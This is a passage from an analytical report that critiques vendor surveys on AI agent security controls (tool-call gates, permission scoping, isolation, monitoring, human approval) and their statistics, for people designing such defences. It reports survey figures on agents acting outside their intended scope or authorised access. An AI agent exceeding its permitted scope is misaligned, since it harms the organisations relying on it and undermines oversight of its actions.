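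The test for missing arguments is easy to overlook because a rule that never applies leaves no sign in the log, as Yu and colleagues found with their Slack rule. The result can also differ between tools behind the same gate. For example, Adversa AI's sample code refuses a call with no target if the tool has a list of permitted targets. If the list is empty, the code lets the call through unless a value matches a forbidden pattern. So the shop should repeat the test for each tool that can change something.

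For false blocks, a supplier's benchmark is a poor substitute for the shop's own calls, since NOMOS and ActGov both blocked much more legitimate work on some tasks than on others. The size of the test matters too. If the gate wrongly blocks none of *n* representative, independent calls, the highest false-block rate still consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is about:

```
3 / n
```

Even if a test of 1,000 calls produces no false blocks, the true false-block rate could still be 0.3%. At that rate, a shop whose agents make 10,000 calls a day would have about 30 wrongly blocked each day. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, the shop would need to test about 3,000 calls and find no false blocks.

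An average delay can also hide slow checks. If one check in 20 takes more than two seconds, independently of the others, about 14% of conversations with three tool calls will include at least one slow check. The shop should ask how long the slowest 5% of checks take, as well as the average. It should separately measure how long held refunds wait for a clerk, which could be hours if a customer writes in the evening.

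## What buyers say they want most

Buyers may not rank these protections in the order suppliers recommend, and where they rank tool-call validation is unknown. VentureBeat, Illumio, Okta, Akto and the Cloud Security Alliance have all published survey results on AI or agent security, but none reports validation as a separate answer alongside permission scoping and action monitoring. The surveys do show some related preferences, though how much they show depends on who answered and how the sponsor worded the question.

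### VentureBeat's three waves

VentureBeat, a technology publication, ran its Pulse survey on AI security and trust from 6 January to 15 March 2026. It names no outside sponsor. The 108 respondents came from organisations with at least 100 employees; 38 answered in January, 50 in February and 20 in March. Just over half worked in technology or software. About a third were vice-presidents or directors, 30% were managers, 22% had no management role and 9% were top executives. VentureBeat does not report how many of them decide what their company buys, so some may not be buyers.

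Preventing unauthorised actions was the top priority in every wave, chosen by between 68% and 72% of respondents. Auditability, the ability to reconstruct what an agent did, fell from 50% in January to 28% in February, then rose to 65% in March. Consistent policy enforcement, applying the same rules whichever company's model runs the agent, rose from 39.5% to 46% between the first two waves. VentureBeat gives no March figure for it.

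VentureBeat does not publish the question or the full list of answers, so validation may have been listed under another name. Respondents could evidently choose more than one answer, because the reported shares for each month add up to more than 100%, and in March the top two alone do.

With so few respondents, it helps to convert the percentages into people. VentureBeat gives only a range for the top answer, but just one set of whole numbers fits it. Only the February wave could produce 72% (36 of 50), and in March only 14 of 20 falls within the range. That leaves 68% for January, or 26 of 38. The table assumes that everyone in each wave answered:

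| Answer | January (38 people) | February (50 people) | March (20 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing unauthorised actions | 26 (68%) | 36 (72%) | 14 (70%) |
| Auditability | 19 (50%) | 14 (28%) | 13 (65%) |
| Consistent policy enforcement | 15 (39.5%) | 23 (46%) | Not published |

In March, preventing unauthorised actions led auditability by one person.

### Which movements mean little

Even if opinion among companies had stayed the same, each wave would have given a somewhat different result because different people answered. This is sampling error. For a random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* chose an answer, the usual 95% margin is:

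```
margin = 1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) / n )
```

In about 95 of 100 such surveys, the true share lies within this margin of the result. For auditability in January, *p* is 0.5 and *n* is 38, which gives a margin of 16 points, so the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from 34% to 66%. The margin is 12 points in February and 21 in March.

A change between two waves has a larger margin than either wave, because both results could be off:

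```
margin of a change = √( first margin² + second margin² )
```

| Change | Size | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent policy enforcement, January to February | Up 6.5 points | 21 points |
| Auditability, January to February | Down 22 points | 20 points |
| Auditability, February to March | Up 37 points | 24 points |
| Auditability, January to March | Up 15 points | 26 points |

The rise in policy enforcement means little, although VentureBeat calls it the largest consistent gain of any capability. If three fewer people had chosen it in February, the share would have been 40%, almost the same as in January.

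Chance could barely explain the drop in auditability, and it is very unlikely to explain the rebound. The January and March results are too close to tell apart, so February is the outlier. According to VentureBeat, teams neglected auditability in the rush to deploy agents, then returned to it when they found they had no record of what the agents had done. That may be right, but the February respondents may also have differed from the others, for example by having fewer agents in use. Readers cannot check because VentureBeat publishes the mix of industries and job levels only for all 108 respondents together.

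A survey that tracks many answers is also more likely to show a change by chance. If ten answers were independent and none had really changed, the probability that at least one would move by more than its margin of error is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A journalist who picks out the largest movements will often be reporting chance variation.

In every wave of VentureBeat's survey, more respondents named unauthorised access to tools or data as the failure they feared most than named any other. That is a better reason to take the fear seriously than the growth VentureBeat also describes. The share rose from 42% in January (16 of 38 people) to 50% in March (10 of 20), but the margin of error on that change is 27 points, so there is no good evidence of growth.

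The figures for monitoring spending have a similar problem. VentureBeat reports that monitoring fell to 24% of security budgets in February and "snapped back" to 45% in March. If these are actually shares of respondents, like the other figures, they represent 12 of 50 people in February and 9 of 20 in March, and the 21-point rise is within its margin of error of 25 points. Auditability rose at the same time, but that adds little evidence because the same 20 people gave both answers in March.

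These margins assume a random sample, which VentureBeat probably did not have. *The agent security gap*, its report on a June survey in the same series, describes the respondents as self-selected and the results as a "directional signal". People who worry about agents may be more willing to answer questions about them, and a larger sample recruited the same way would have the same bias. VentureBeat also treats the March wave of the earlier survey as directional, and bases its main analysis on January and February.

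The top answer, preventing unauthorised actions, has stronger support. Across the three waves, 76 of 108 respondents (70%) chose it, with a margin of error of 9 percentage points, while 46 (43%) chose auditability. Self-selection could have inflated both shares, but it would explain the gap only if it favoured preventing unauthorised actions over auditability.

### One outcome, several ways to reach it

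VentureBeat concludes from this result that "The demand is for permissioning, not prompting." Ruling out prompting is reasonable, since an instruction in a prompt does not prevent anything by itself. But the data don't show demand for permissioning in particular, because preventing unauthorised actions is an outcome and permission scoping is only one way to achieve it.

Suppose three managers at the shop all tick "prevent unauthorised actions" because they are worried about the 350-euro refund. One wants to take the refund tool away from the agent. Another wants a policy gate that refuses any refund above 200 euros. The third wants a clerk to approve each large refund. All three want the same outcome but would buy different products. The 70% is therefore no better evidence of demand for permissioning, as VentureBeat presents it, than of demand for validation by policy gates.

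A single gate that handles every agent's tool calls could contribute to all three capabilities in VentureBeat's results. It can block an unauthorised refund, apply the same limit whichever model wrote the call, and record which rule it used. A company might still buy a gate if it ranked auditability first, or buy something else if it ranked prevention first.

Illumio's survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers comes closer to asking about mechanisms, because respondents named their two main controls for AI (Zorz, 2026, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*). Explicitly defining what an agent may do came last, chosen by about a quarter of respondents. Guardrails, outside containment and human oversight were near the top.

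Illumio sells software that limits which systems on a company's network can connect to one another, so that an intruder in one cannot easily reach the rest. It therefore has an interest in both results. Outside containment ranked high, which suggests demand for what Illumio sells, and the low ranking of defined permissions suggests that companies need to be told to restrict their agents more.

Sampling error matters much less here than in VentureBeat's survey, because with 1,100 respondents the margin of error on a 25% share is under 3 percentage points. But defined permissions, in last place, may not be far behind the other controls. If everyone chose exactly two controls, the shares add up to 200%. The lowest share was about 25%, so the list had at most eight controls, and with eight they would all have tied. With six, the average share would have been 33%. Without the other percentages,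 a reader cannot tell whether buyers neglect defined permissions or just like three other controls somewhat better.

The two surveys can both be right. For example, 100 buyers might all want to prevent unauthorised actions. If each named two main controls, 60 might choose guardrails, 60 human oversight, 55 containment and 25 defined permissions. Defined permissions would then rank last at 25%, even though they are one way to achieve what every buyer wants.

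Something similar happened within Illumio's own survey. Most respondents agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than trying to predict every threat. They could agree without giving up another control, but choosing only two controls forced them to leave some out. The phrase "main controls" may also have led people to name what their company already uses rather than what they would most like to have.

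Raghu Nandakumara, Illumio's vice-president of industry strategy, blames the difficulty of the work. He argues that companies struggle to define what a new agent should be allowed to do and don't want to disrupt a useful workflow, so they put off the restrictions until they understand the agent better, and then rarely return to them. The manual work behind Yu and colleagues' rules supports his point that permissions are hard to define, but the rest is one executive's interpretation. Some respondents may have thought of permissions as groundwork for other controls rather than as a control in their own right.

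It is also unclear which answer a buyer who wanted tool-call validation would have chosen. The rule "refunds up to 200 euros" defines what the agent may do, so it could belong to the answer that came last. The gate that enforces the rule sits outside the model, so another respondent might count it as outside containment. Zorz describes guardrails as instructions and constraints built into the AI itself, which would exclude a separate gate. But many suppliers call such a gate a guardrail, and some respondents may have done the same.

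### Least privilege in Okta's study

Okta sells identity products, which control who and what can log in to a company's systems. It paid the research firm AlphaSights to survey 150 IT and security decision-makers in January 2026. In Okta's *Survey* (2026), least privilege had the highest average rank of the benefits respondents considered. On its face, this is a direct endorsement of permission scoping.

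Respondents ranked only the possible benefits of a solution like Cross App Access (XAA), a protocol that Okta promotes for approving, limiting and revoking agents' access to applications. Someone who thought that checking each refund mattered more than any access protocol would have had little opportunity to say so. The result indicates which benefit of an access protocol appeals most to buyers, but not how they would rank access limits against validation or isolation.

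Okta's two ways of counting also give different top priorities. Least privilege had the best average rank, but more respondents cited centralised governance, the ability to manage or revoke access from one place. This can happen if respondents ranked only the benefits that mattered to them. For example, if four out of ten people list least privilege and all put it first, while nine list centralised governance and mostly put it second, least privilege has the better average rank even though fewer people listed it.

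How respondents rank their concerns depends on the answers a survey offers. Data leakage worried 83% of respondents and over-privileged access 80%, and these two also had the highest average ranks. Okta mentions unauthorised agent actions only after them, although VentureBeat's respondents feared unauthorised access most and put preventing unauthorised actions first. These categories overlap. If the shop's agent has access to every customer's address and emails the whole list to a stranger, the incident involves too much access, an unauthorised action and a data leak. A respondent's choice among the three is therefore weak evidence of which protection they would buy. The order of the top two is also uncertain, because each share has a margin of error of about 6 points.

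Other figures make Okta look good but are not very informative. 95% of respondents said XAA would improve their confidence in deploying AI, but Okta reports no comparison with other protections, and it is easy to agree that a security standard would help. Okta also reports that 98% will consider agent controls to some degree when they renew software contracts. This includes 17% who call the controls a significant requirement, 59% who call them a strong positive influence and 22% who call them a moderate one. Only the 17%, about 26 people, come close to saying that they would refuse to renew without them.

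Okta then reports that 76% see XAA as a critical or strong influence on what they buy. That is the sum of the 17% and the 59%, so the renewal question may have been about XAA rather than agent controls in general. A supplier of policy gates should be careful about citing its results as evidence of demand for policy gates.

In Okta's study, 49% of leaders called audit trails critical before an agent goes into production, almost the same as the 50% who chose auditability in VentureBeat's January wave. The questions differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but it is a little more reason to treat VentureBeat's 28% in February as the exception.

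### Bundled answers and other sponsors

Of these sponsors, Akto has the most direct interest in tool-call validation, because it sells software that inspects an agent's tool calls and can block them before they run. Akto's *The 2025 State of Agentic AI Security Report* (2025) covers more than 100 chief information security officers, AI security leaders and architects. It found that 60% prioritised "Policy Guardrails, Runtime Enforcement, and AI Traffic Monitoring" as their top investments for 2026.

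The figure combines three answers. One is clearly monitoring, and at least one of the others may include validation. If 60% chose at least one of the three, the share for runtime enforcement alone could be anything from 0% to 60%. If the question offered the three as a single package, respondents could not choose one over another. Either way, the figure does not show that buyers want validation more than monitoring. With about 100 respondents, it also has a margin of error of about 10 points.

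Akto found that 94% of respondents plan to evaluate purpose-built platforms for agent security, but Akto sells this type of product, and those who evaluate one may not buy it. Its question about confidence is more relevant to tool calls. 42% of respondents were unconfident about securing the interactions between agents and other systems, and 30% were neutral. This suggests that security teams see a problem where tool calls happen, but it doesn't show which remedy they prefer.

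The Cloud Security Alliance separated monitoring from permissions in a January 2026 survey of 418 IT and security professionals, paid for by Token Security, which sells identity security for AI agents and other software. According to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds that 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*, organisations' priorities after incidents with agents were risk management (29%), monitoring (28%) and permission control (19%). The first two are practically tied. If each respondent gave one answer, the 9-point gap between monitoring and permission control is larger than its margin of error, which is about 6 or 7 points for the whole sample and 8 if only those with an incident answered.

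Buyers here ranked monitoring above permission control, while Okta's buyers ranked least privilege highest on average, above audit trails and every other benefit. The surveys' different settings may explain this. A company that has just had an incident may have struggled to find out what its agent did, and so would want better records. Okta asked about the benefits of an access-control product, so a high rank for access limits is unsurprising. Neither result is a general ranking of the two protections.

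One item in the same survey resembles validation. The Paypers reports that 79% of respondents expected context-aware controls to be important or very important over the next two years. A gate that compares a refund with the customer's order and request would be such a control, but so would a login system that blocks access from an unusual location. Respondents rated the importance of these controls without having to choose between them and anything else.

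Jitterbit's *‘AI Accountability’ tops list of enterprise requirements for new AI tools* (2026) reports that 47% of respondents called "AI accountability" the most important factor when they evaluate new AI tools. This is a more extreme example of a broad result that suits the sponsor, which describes itself as a leader in "accountable AI". Almost any protection could count towards accountability, including an audit log, a clerk's approval or a gate that refuses calls, so the figure doesn't help in choosing between them.

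Some survey questions are about suppliers rather than outcomes or mechanisms. In VentureBeat's June survey of 107 people, 45% of whom made the final decision on AI purchases, 59% planned to adopt, add or replace a security product for agents within a year. OpenAI was the supplier most often under consideration, at 34%, followed by Google at 30% and Anthropic at 29%. Only 12% were considering a product for managing agents' identities. A company can also limit an agent's permissions with tools from its model or cloud provider, so this low figure doesn't necessarily contradict the enthusiasm for least privilege in Okta's study. A plan to buy from OpenAI could mean strict schemas, a text filter, approval prompts, isolation or all of them.

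### Where validation could be in the answers

For each of these surveys, a buyer who wanted tool-call validation could have picked an answer, but so could a buyer who wanted something else:

| Survey | Answer | What a respondent might have meant |
|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat, early 2026 | Preventing unauthorised actions | Validation, permission scoping, isolation or human approval |
| VentureBeat, early 2026 | Consistent policy enforcement | Validation at a shared gate, or the same permissions everywhere |
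| Illumio | Defining what an agent may do | Permission scoping, or the rules in a policy gate |
| Illumio | Outside containment | Isolation, network limits or a policy gate |
| Okta | Least privilege | Permission scoping, possibly with limits for each task |
| Akto | Guardrails, runtime enforcement and traffic monitoring | Validation, text filters, monitoring or a mixture |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Permission control | Permission scoping, or checks on each action |

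Adding the shares together would not show where validation ranks, because nobody knows how much of each answer refers to it. Respondents to different surveys may also have understood the same word differently. The clearest example is "guardrails". In Illumio's ranking, guardrails are part of the AI itself, while Akto sells them as checks on calls that run outside the model, so a buyer could want one kind and reject the other.

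In a survey of 202 technology and security leaders for the company Cequence Security, Enterprise Management Associates asked separately about checking an agent's authority at the moment it acts and giving agents least privilege. As Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* describes them, those questions covered what companies do, not what they want most.

A question that could rank validation would describe each mechanism in plain words and make respondents choose. For example:

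> Your company has an AI agent that can pay refunds. Which one of these would you add first?
>
> - Check the details of each payment request against rules before it runs
> - Limit in advance which tools and data the agent can use
> - Run the agent in an environment cut off from other systems
> - Record and analyse what the agent does
> - Have a person approve large payments

The survey should show the answers in a random order, because people tend to favour those near the top of a list. It should also repeat the question for an agent that only looks up records, since a buyer may want approval for payments but monitoring for lookups. This would give a separate ranking for each kind of agent instead of one that averages over very different risks.

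Such a survey needs many more people than VentureBeat had. When respondents choose one answer, the margin on the gap between two shares, *p* and *q*, is:

```
margin of the gap = 1.96 × √( (p + q − (p − q)²) / n )
```

If 30% of buyers chose validation and 25% chose permission scoping, the margin of error on that 5-point gap would be about 20 points in a random sample of 50. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 850 respondents. Illumio's sample of 1,100 would be large enough if its respondents resembled buyers in general.

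## What organisations have actually put in place

Surveys suggest that many companies lack protections that buyers say they want. Early in 2026, 70% of VentureBeat's respondents prioritised preventing unauthorised actions. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) reported in August that only 34.2% of the organisations it surveyed checked an agent's authority when the agent acted. The two surveys had different respondents, so the difference between these figures doesn't measure how many companies lack the protections they want.

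EMA surveyed people at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. It did the survey for Cequence Security. In Global Security Mag's *New Cequence & EMA Research*, Cequence's chief technology officer, Shreyans Mehta, says the company's product enforces authorisation "at the moment an agent acts". A low figure for that practice helps Cequence sell the product.

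Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) covers 306 chief information security officers and other security executives. VentureBeat followed its June survey with another wave later in the summer, reported in *Four of five enterprises that secured AI agent identities*. Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) gives further results from the survey of 418 people that Token Security paid for. The table also includes a figure from Illumio's survey, which Zorz reports.

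| Protection | Share | Who answered, and when | Sponsor | What they reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-call validation | 34.2% | EMA: 202 leaders, published August 2026 | Cequence Security | They evaluate authorisation when an agent attempts a specific action |
| Tool-call validation | 45% | Okta: 306 security executives, June 2026 | Okta | They are confident they can authorise individual tool calls "using context and intent clues" |
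| Permission scoping | 32.7% | EMA, as above | Cequence Security | New agents receive only the access their task requires |
| Permission scoping | 49%, later 65% | VentureBeat: 107 people in June 2026, then a later summer wave | VentureBeat's own research | They enforce scoped permissions at runtime |
| Permission scoping | 32% | VentureBeat, June | VentureBeat's own research | Every agent has its own scoped, managed identity |
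| Isolation | 30%, later 18% | VentureBeat, both waves | VentureBeat's own research | They isolate their highest-risk agents in sandboxes |
| Action monitoring | 47% | VentureBeat, June | VentureBeat's own research | They observe agent activity |
| Action monitoring | 32.2% | EMA, as above | Cequence Security | They can detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes by automated means |
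| Action monitoring | 49% | Illumio: 1,100 decision-makers, published October 2026 | Illumio | They can see and audit every action an agent takes |
| Human approval | 38% | Cloud Security Alliance: 418 professionals, January 2026 | Token Security | They require approval when an agent exceeds its scope |

EMA's three figures represent 69, 66 and 65 people. Each has a margin of error of more than 6 points, so they don't show that any one of these practices is more common than the others.

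None of the results covers schema checks, provenance or model judges. The two figures for tool-call validation are also less precise than they appear. EMA's 34.2% may include gates that check only whether the agent is allowed to use a tool, not the call's arguments.

Okta's 45% is the share who agreed with a statement that the report words as "I know what my agents can do". Fewer than 30% strongly agreed. A security chief with a list of the agent's tools could agree without checking any calls. The figure also measures confidence, which EMA's survey shows can far exceed practice. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports that 94% of EMA's respondents were very or somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed. Since only 32.7% limited access to the task, at least 61% were confident without that limit.

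### Why two-thirds and one-third can both be right

VentureBeat's later wave found that 65% of companies enforced permissions at runtime, almost twice EMA's 34.2%. The shop could count towards the first figure but not the second. Suppose its agent's login, `refunds-1`, has a standing right to issue refunds. The payment system checks the login on every call and would reject an attempt to pay a supplier, so the shop enforces scoped permissions at runtime. But the system doesn't check whether this customer should receive this refund. If EMA asked when the shop evaluates authorisation, it could answer that it relies on standing permissions.

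In EMA's survey, 21.3% gave that answer and another 37.6% relied on periodic policy reviews, according to IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope*. Any of these organisations might also have systems that enforce the permissions between reviews, so anywhere from 34% to 93% of EMA's respondents could have said yes to VentureBeat's question.

The surveys also sampled companies of different sizes. About two-thirds of VentureBeat's June respondents worked at companies with 101 to 1,000 employees, while EMA surveyed only organisations with at least 1,000. Larger companies may find it harder to apply one check to every agent, but neither survey shows that this explains the difference in their results.

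The changes between VentureBeat's waves also need caution. Runtime enforcement rose by 16 points and isolation fell by 12. If the later wave was about as large as June's, the margins of error are 13 and 11 points, so chance alone probably does not explain the changes. But so many companies are unlikely to have removed isolation within a few months. A different mix of respondents is a more plausible explanation, because people chose whether to take part.

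Some respondents may also have picked only the answer that described them best, although they could choose several. In June, the shares for observing, enforcing and isolating add up to 126%, so if everyone chose at least one of the three, at most 26% chose more than one. But a company that enforces permissions normally keeps some record of what its agents do, so VentureBeat may have undercounted monitoring, and perhaps isolation. In the later wave, only 8% both enforced permissions and isolated their riskiest agents. If the two practices were unrelated, about 12% would have done both.

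Results on identity depend just as much on wording. EMA found that 54.5% of organisations required and enforced a unique identity for every agent. VentureBeat's figure was 32%, but it asked about identities that were also scoped, meaning they had narrow permissions. If the shop gave `refunds-1` its own login but let it pay suppliers and change prices, the agent would have a unique identity but not a scoped one.

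Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) describes another Cloud Security Alliance survey, which polled 228 professionals in January. 43% said their organisation used shared or generic service accounts for agents, 36% said it gave agents dedicated identities, and 31% said it let agents operate under a person's identity. The shares overlap because a company can use several methods, so the 36% may include companies that give only some of their agents a dedicated identity.

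### How often agents exceed their limits

Of EMA's respondents, 65% reported that an agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorised access. TechInformed breaks this down into 29% who reported a measurable impact, such as lost money or exposed data, and 36% who caught the problem before it had a material effect. Because these add up to 65%, both must be shares of everyone surveyed, which means about 45% of affected organisations had a measurable impact. SecureWorld and IT Brew both mistakenly present the 29% as a share of affected organisations.

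The Cloud Security Alliance's figure of 53% for agents that exceed their permissions comes from a different survey. The Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports 445 responses, collected in September and November 2025. Zenity, which sells security software for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Its chief executive, Ben Kliger, describes scope violations as "routine for 9 in 10 organizations". He seems to have counted everyone except the 8% who answered "never", so his figure may include people who see violations rarely or don't know.

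Surveys that ask about incidents vary even more:

- 47% of respondents to the Zenity survey had a security incident involving an agent in the past year.
- 65% of respondents to the Token Security survey had at least one incident in the past year.
- 54% of VentureBeat's June respondents had an incident or a near-miss, but only 18% had a confirmed incident.
- Gravitee, a supplier of software for managing connections between systems, found incidents at 88% of organisations in a survey that VentureBeat cites, while DIGIT's *Half of Firms Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports on more recent research from the same company.

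These figures count things that are too different to average. If an agent proposes a 350-euro refund and the gate refuses it, one company might count that as a near-miss, another as an incident and a third as ordinary operation. Organisations can also report only the violations they notice.

### Why companies don't do more

Illumio's Raghu Nandakumara blames the difficulty of defining permissions for a new agent. The surveys give this explanation some indirect support. In Illumio's survey, 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards, though this doesn't show why. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey of 228 people, 43% said that setting up authentication and credentials for a typical agent took one to ten days of engineering work, and 32% didn't know how long it took. In Okta's earlier study of 150 decision-makers, 57% considered the effort to secure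 agents, applications and workflows high.

These answers cover the work of connecting and securing an agent, but not the time it takes to write and test rules such as the shop's cap on an order's total, which would be additional work. The manual work behind Yu and colleagues' rules is better evidence of that time than any of the surveys.

The Token Security survey gives more direct evidence that companies avoid blocking agents. When an agent exceeds its scope, 38% of organisations surveyed require a person to approve the action, 24% log it, and 11% block it automatically. This fits the idea that refusals disrupt useful work. Requiring approval may also be sensible, since a request outside an agent's scope can be legitimate and a person can tell when it is. Many companies have had some disruption from security work. In EMA's survey, 67.8% said that a security or governance review had delayed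 or stopped a deployment, though a review before launch is different from a gate that blocks calls.

Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,000 security and engineering staff for 1Password, which sells software for storing passwords and other credentials. The survey found that 40% of developers gave agents persistent access to systems and secrets. Jason Meller, a vice-president at 1Password, argues that people have refused for twenty years to slow down for security, so the secure option has to become the easy one.

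Itamar Apelblat, Token Security's chief executive, makes a similar argument in Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* (2026). His company found that 51% of external actions by agentic chatbots relied on credentials written into their settings. He attributes this to "convenience, speed, and fragmented ownership", and says that a fixed key is still the quickest way to get a demonstration working. Both explanations are plausible, and both favour products that make credentials easier to manage, but the percentages don't show why these habits exist.

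Many companies also use the protection that comes with their model or cloud service. In VentureBeat's June survey, 51% used OpenAI's guardrails, and 82% named a product from a model or cloud provider as their main layer of security. In the later wave, 92% relied on such providers. Only a few per cent of respondents in June chose any given product from a specialist security company.

Such products may be text filters or policy gates, so a company can end up with a different protection from the one it wanted. Customers rated their satisfaction 4.2 out of 5 on average, which VentureBeat attributes to convenience and low friction. They might also be satisfied because the product works well, or they might never have tested it.

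Agents take up a small part of security budgets. In VentureBeat's June survey, 46% of respondents put the share at 6–10% and 34% at 5% or less. Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, reports a similar average of 6% from a February survey of 300 enterprise leaders by Arkose Labs, which sells protection against fraud and bots. Whether 6% is too little depends on how much of the company's work agents do. Protections that come with a model subscription may not appear in the security budget.

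Okta's survey is stronger evidence that money matters, because Okta asked respondents what held them back and 39% cited budget and headcount. A larger share, 48%, cited a lack of visibility into AI identities. A company cannot write rules for agents it doesn't know about, and 82% of organisations in the Token Security survey had discovered at least one unknown agent in the past year.

EMA similarly concludes that 47% of organisations cannot reliably list all their agents, but SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* shows that this includes 18% with a manual inventory. An organisation with only one agent could keep a reliable list by hand.

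The people who want a protection may also lack the authority to require it. In EMA's survey, chief information officers and chief technology officers approve agent deployments at 54.5% of organisations, while the head of security does so at 15.8%. Security staff might therefore express a strong preference in surveys but have little influence on what their company launches. None of these surveys tests this by comparing the two groups' answers within the same company.

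### Why the surveys cannot rank protections by effect

No survey described here shows which protection lowers the rate of incidents. VentureBeat's June results come closest. In the past year, 47 of the 74 organisations where some agents shared credentials (63.5%) had an incident or near-miss, compared with 9 of the 22 where every agent had its own scoped identity (40.9%). VentureBeat calls this an association, not proof of cause, but says the size of the gap "suggests significance". The gap is 22.6 points with a margin of error of about 23, so chance could explain it. If two more of the 22 organisations had reported an incident, the gap would have been under 14 points.

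A larger sample would reduce the role of chance, but these surveys would still be cross-sectional, recording each organisation's protections and recent incidents only once. Companies with a protection may differ from the rest in other ways that affect incidents. In VentureBeat's survey, 63% of companies with more than 1,000 employees had an incident or near-miss, compared with 49% of smaller ones. Only 20% of the larger companies isolated their riskiest agents, compared with 35% of the smaller ones. Larger companies probably run more agents, which gives them more chances of an incident. Isolation could therefore appear to prevent incidents even if it had no effect.

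The order of events is also unclear. Of the organisations that had an incident or near-miss, 42.1% planned to adopt, add or replace security tools for agents within 90 days, compared with 14.0% of those without one. If the shop lost money in March, gave every agent its own identity in April and answered a survey in June, it would count as a company with scoped identities that had an incident, even though the incident came first.

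Protections can also change how many incidents a company notices:

```
reported incident rate = true incident rate × share of incidents noticed
```

Suppose 60 of 100 companies without a policy gate have an incident, but only 40% of those 60 notice it, so 24 report one. Among 100 companies with a gate and good logs, suppose 30 have an incident and 90% of those 30 notice it, so 27 report one. Slightly more of the companies with a gate and good logs report an incident, even though half as many have one.

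Okta's comparison of mature and less mature companies is also largely circular. Okta reports that 50% of companies with "advanced" governance can revoke an agent's access within minutes, compared with 26% of all companies. But it defines advanced governance as having automated, real-time access controls and continuous monitoring, which largely includes fast revocation. The result is therefore weak evidence that moving up Okta's scale causes any improvement.

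According to IT Brew, EMA's report makes the stronger causal claim that the gap between an agent's permissions and its needs is the "direct mechanism" behind the 65% incident rate. It also describes task-by-task limits as the most consequential control available. The causal claim may be true, and it is consistent with the reasons for least privilege, but the share of companies with broad permissions and the share with incidents are not enough to establish it. Comparing incident rates between the 66 respondents with least privilege and the other 136 would be a start, although differences in size, timing and detection could distort the comparison.

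Better evidence would come from following the same companies over time, recording when each one adopted a protection and how many tool calls its agents made. An outside auditor could look for incidents in the same way at every company. A company with many similar agents could run a smaller test by putting a new gate in front of a randomly chosen half of them. The same reviewers would then check a sample of completed calls from both halves without being told which agents had the gate.
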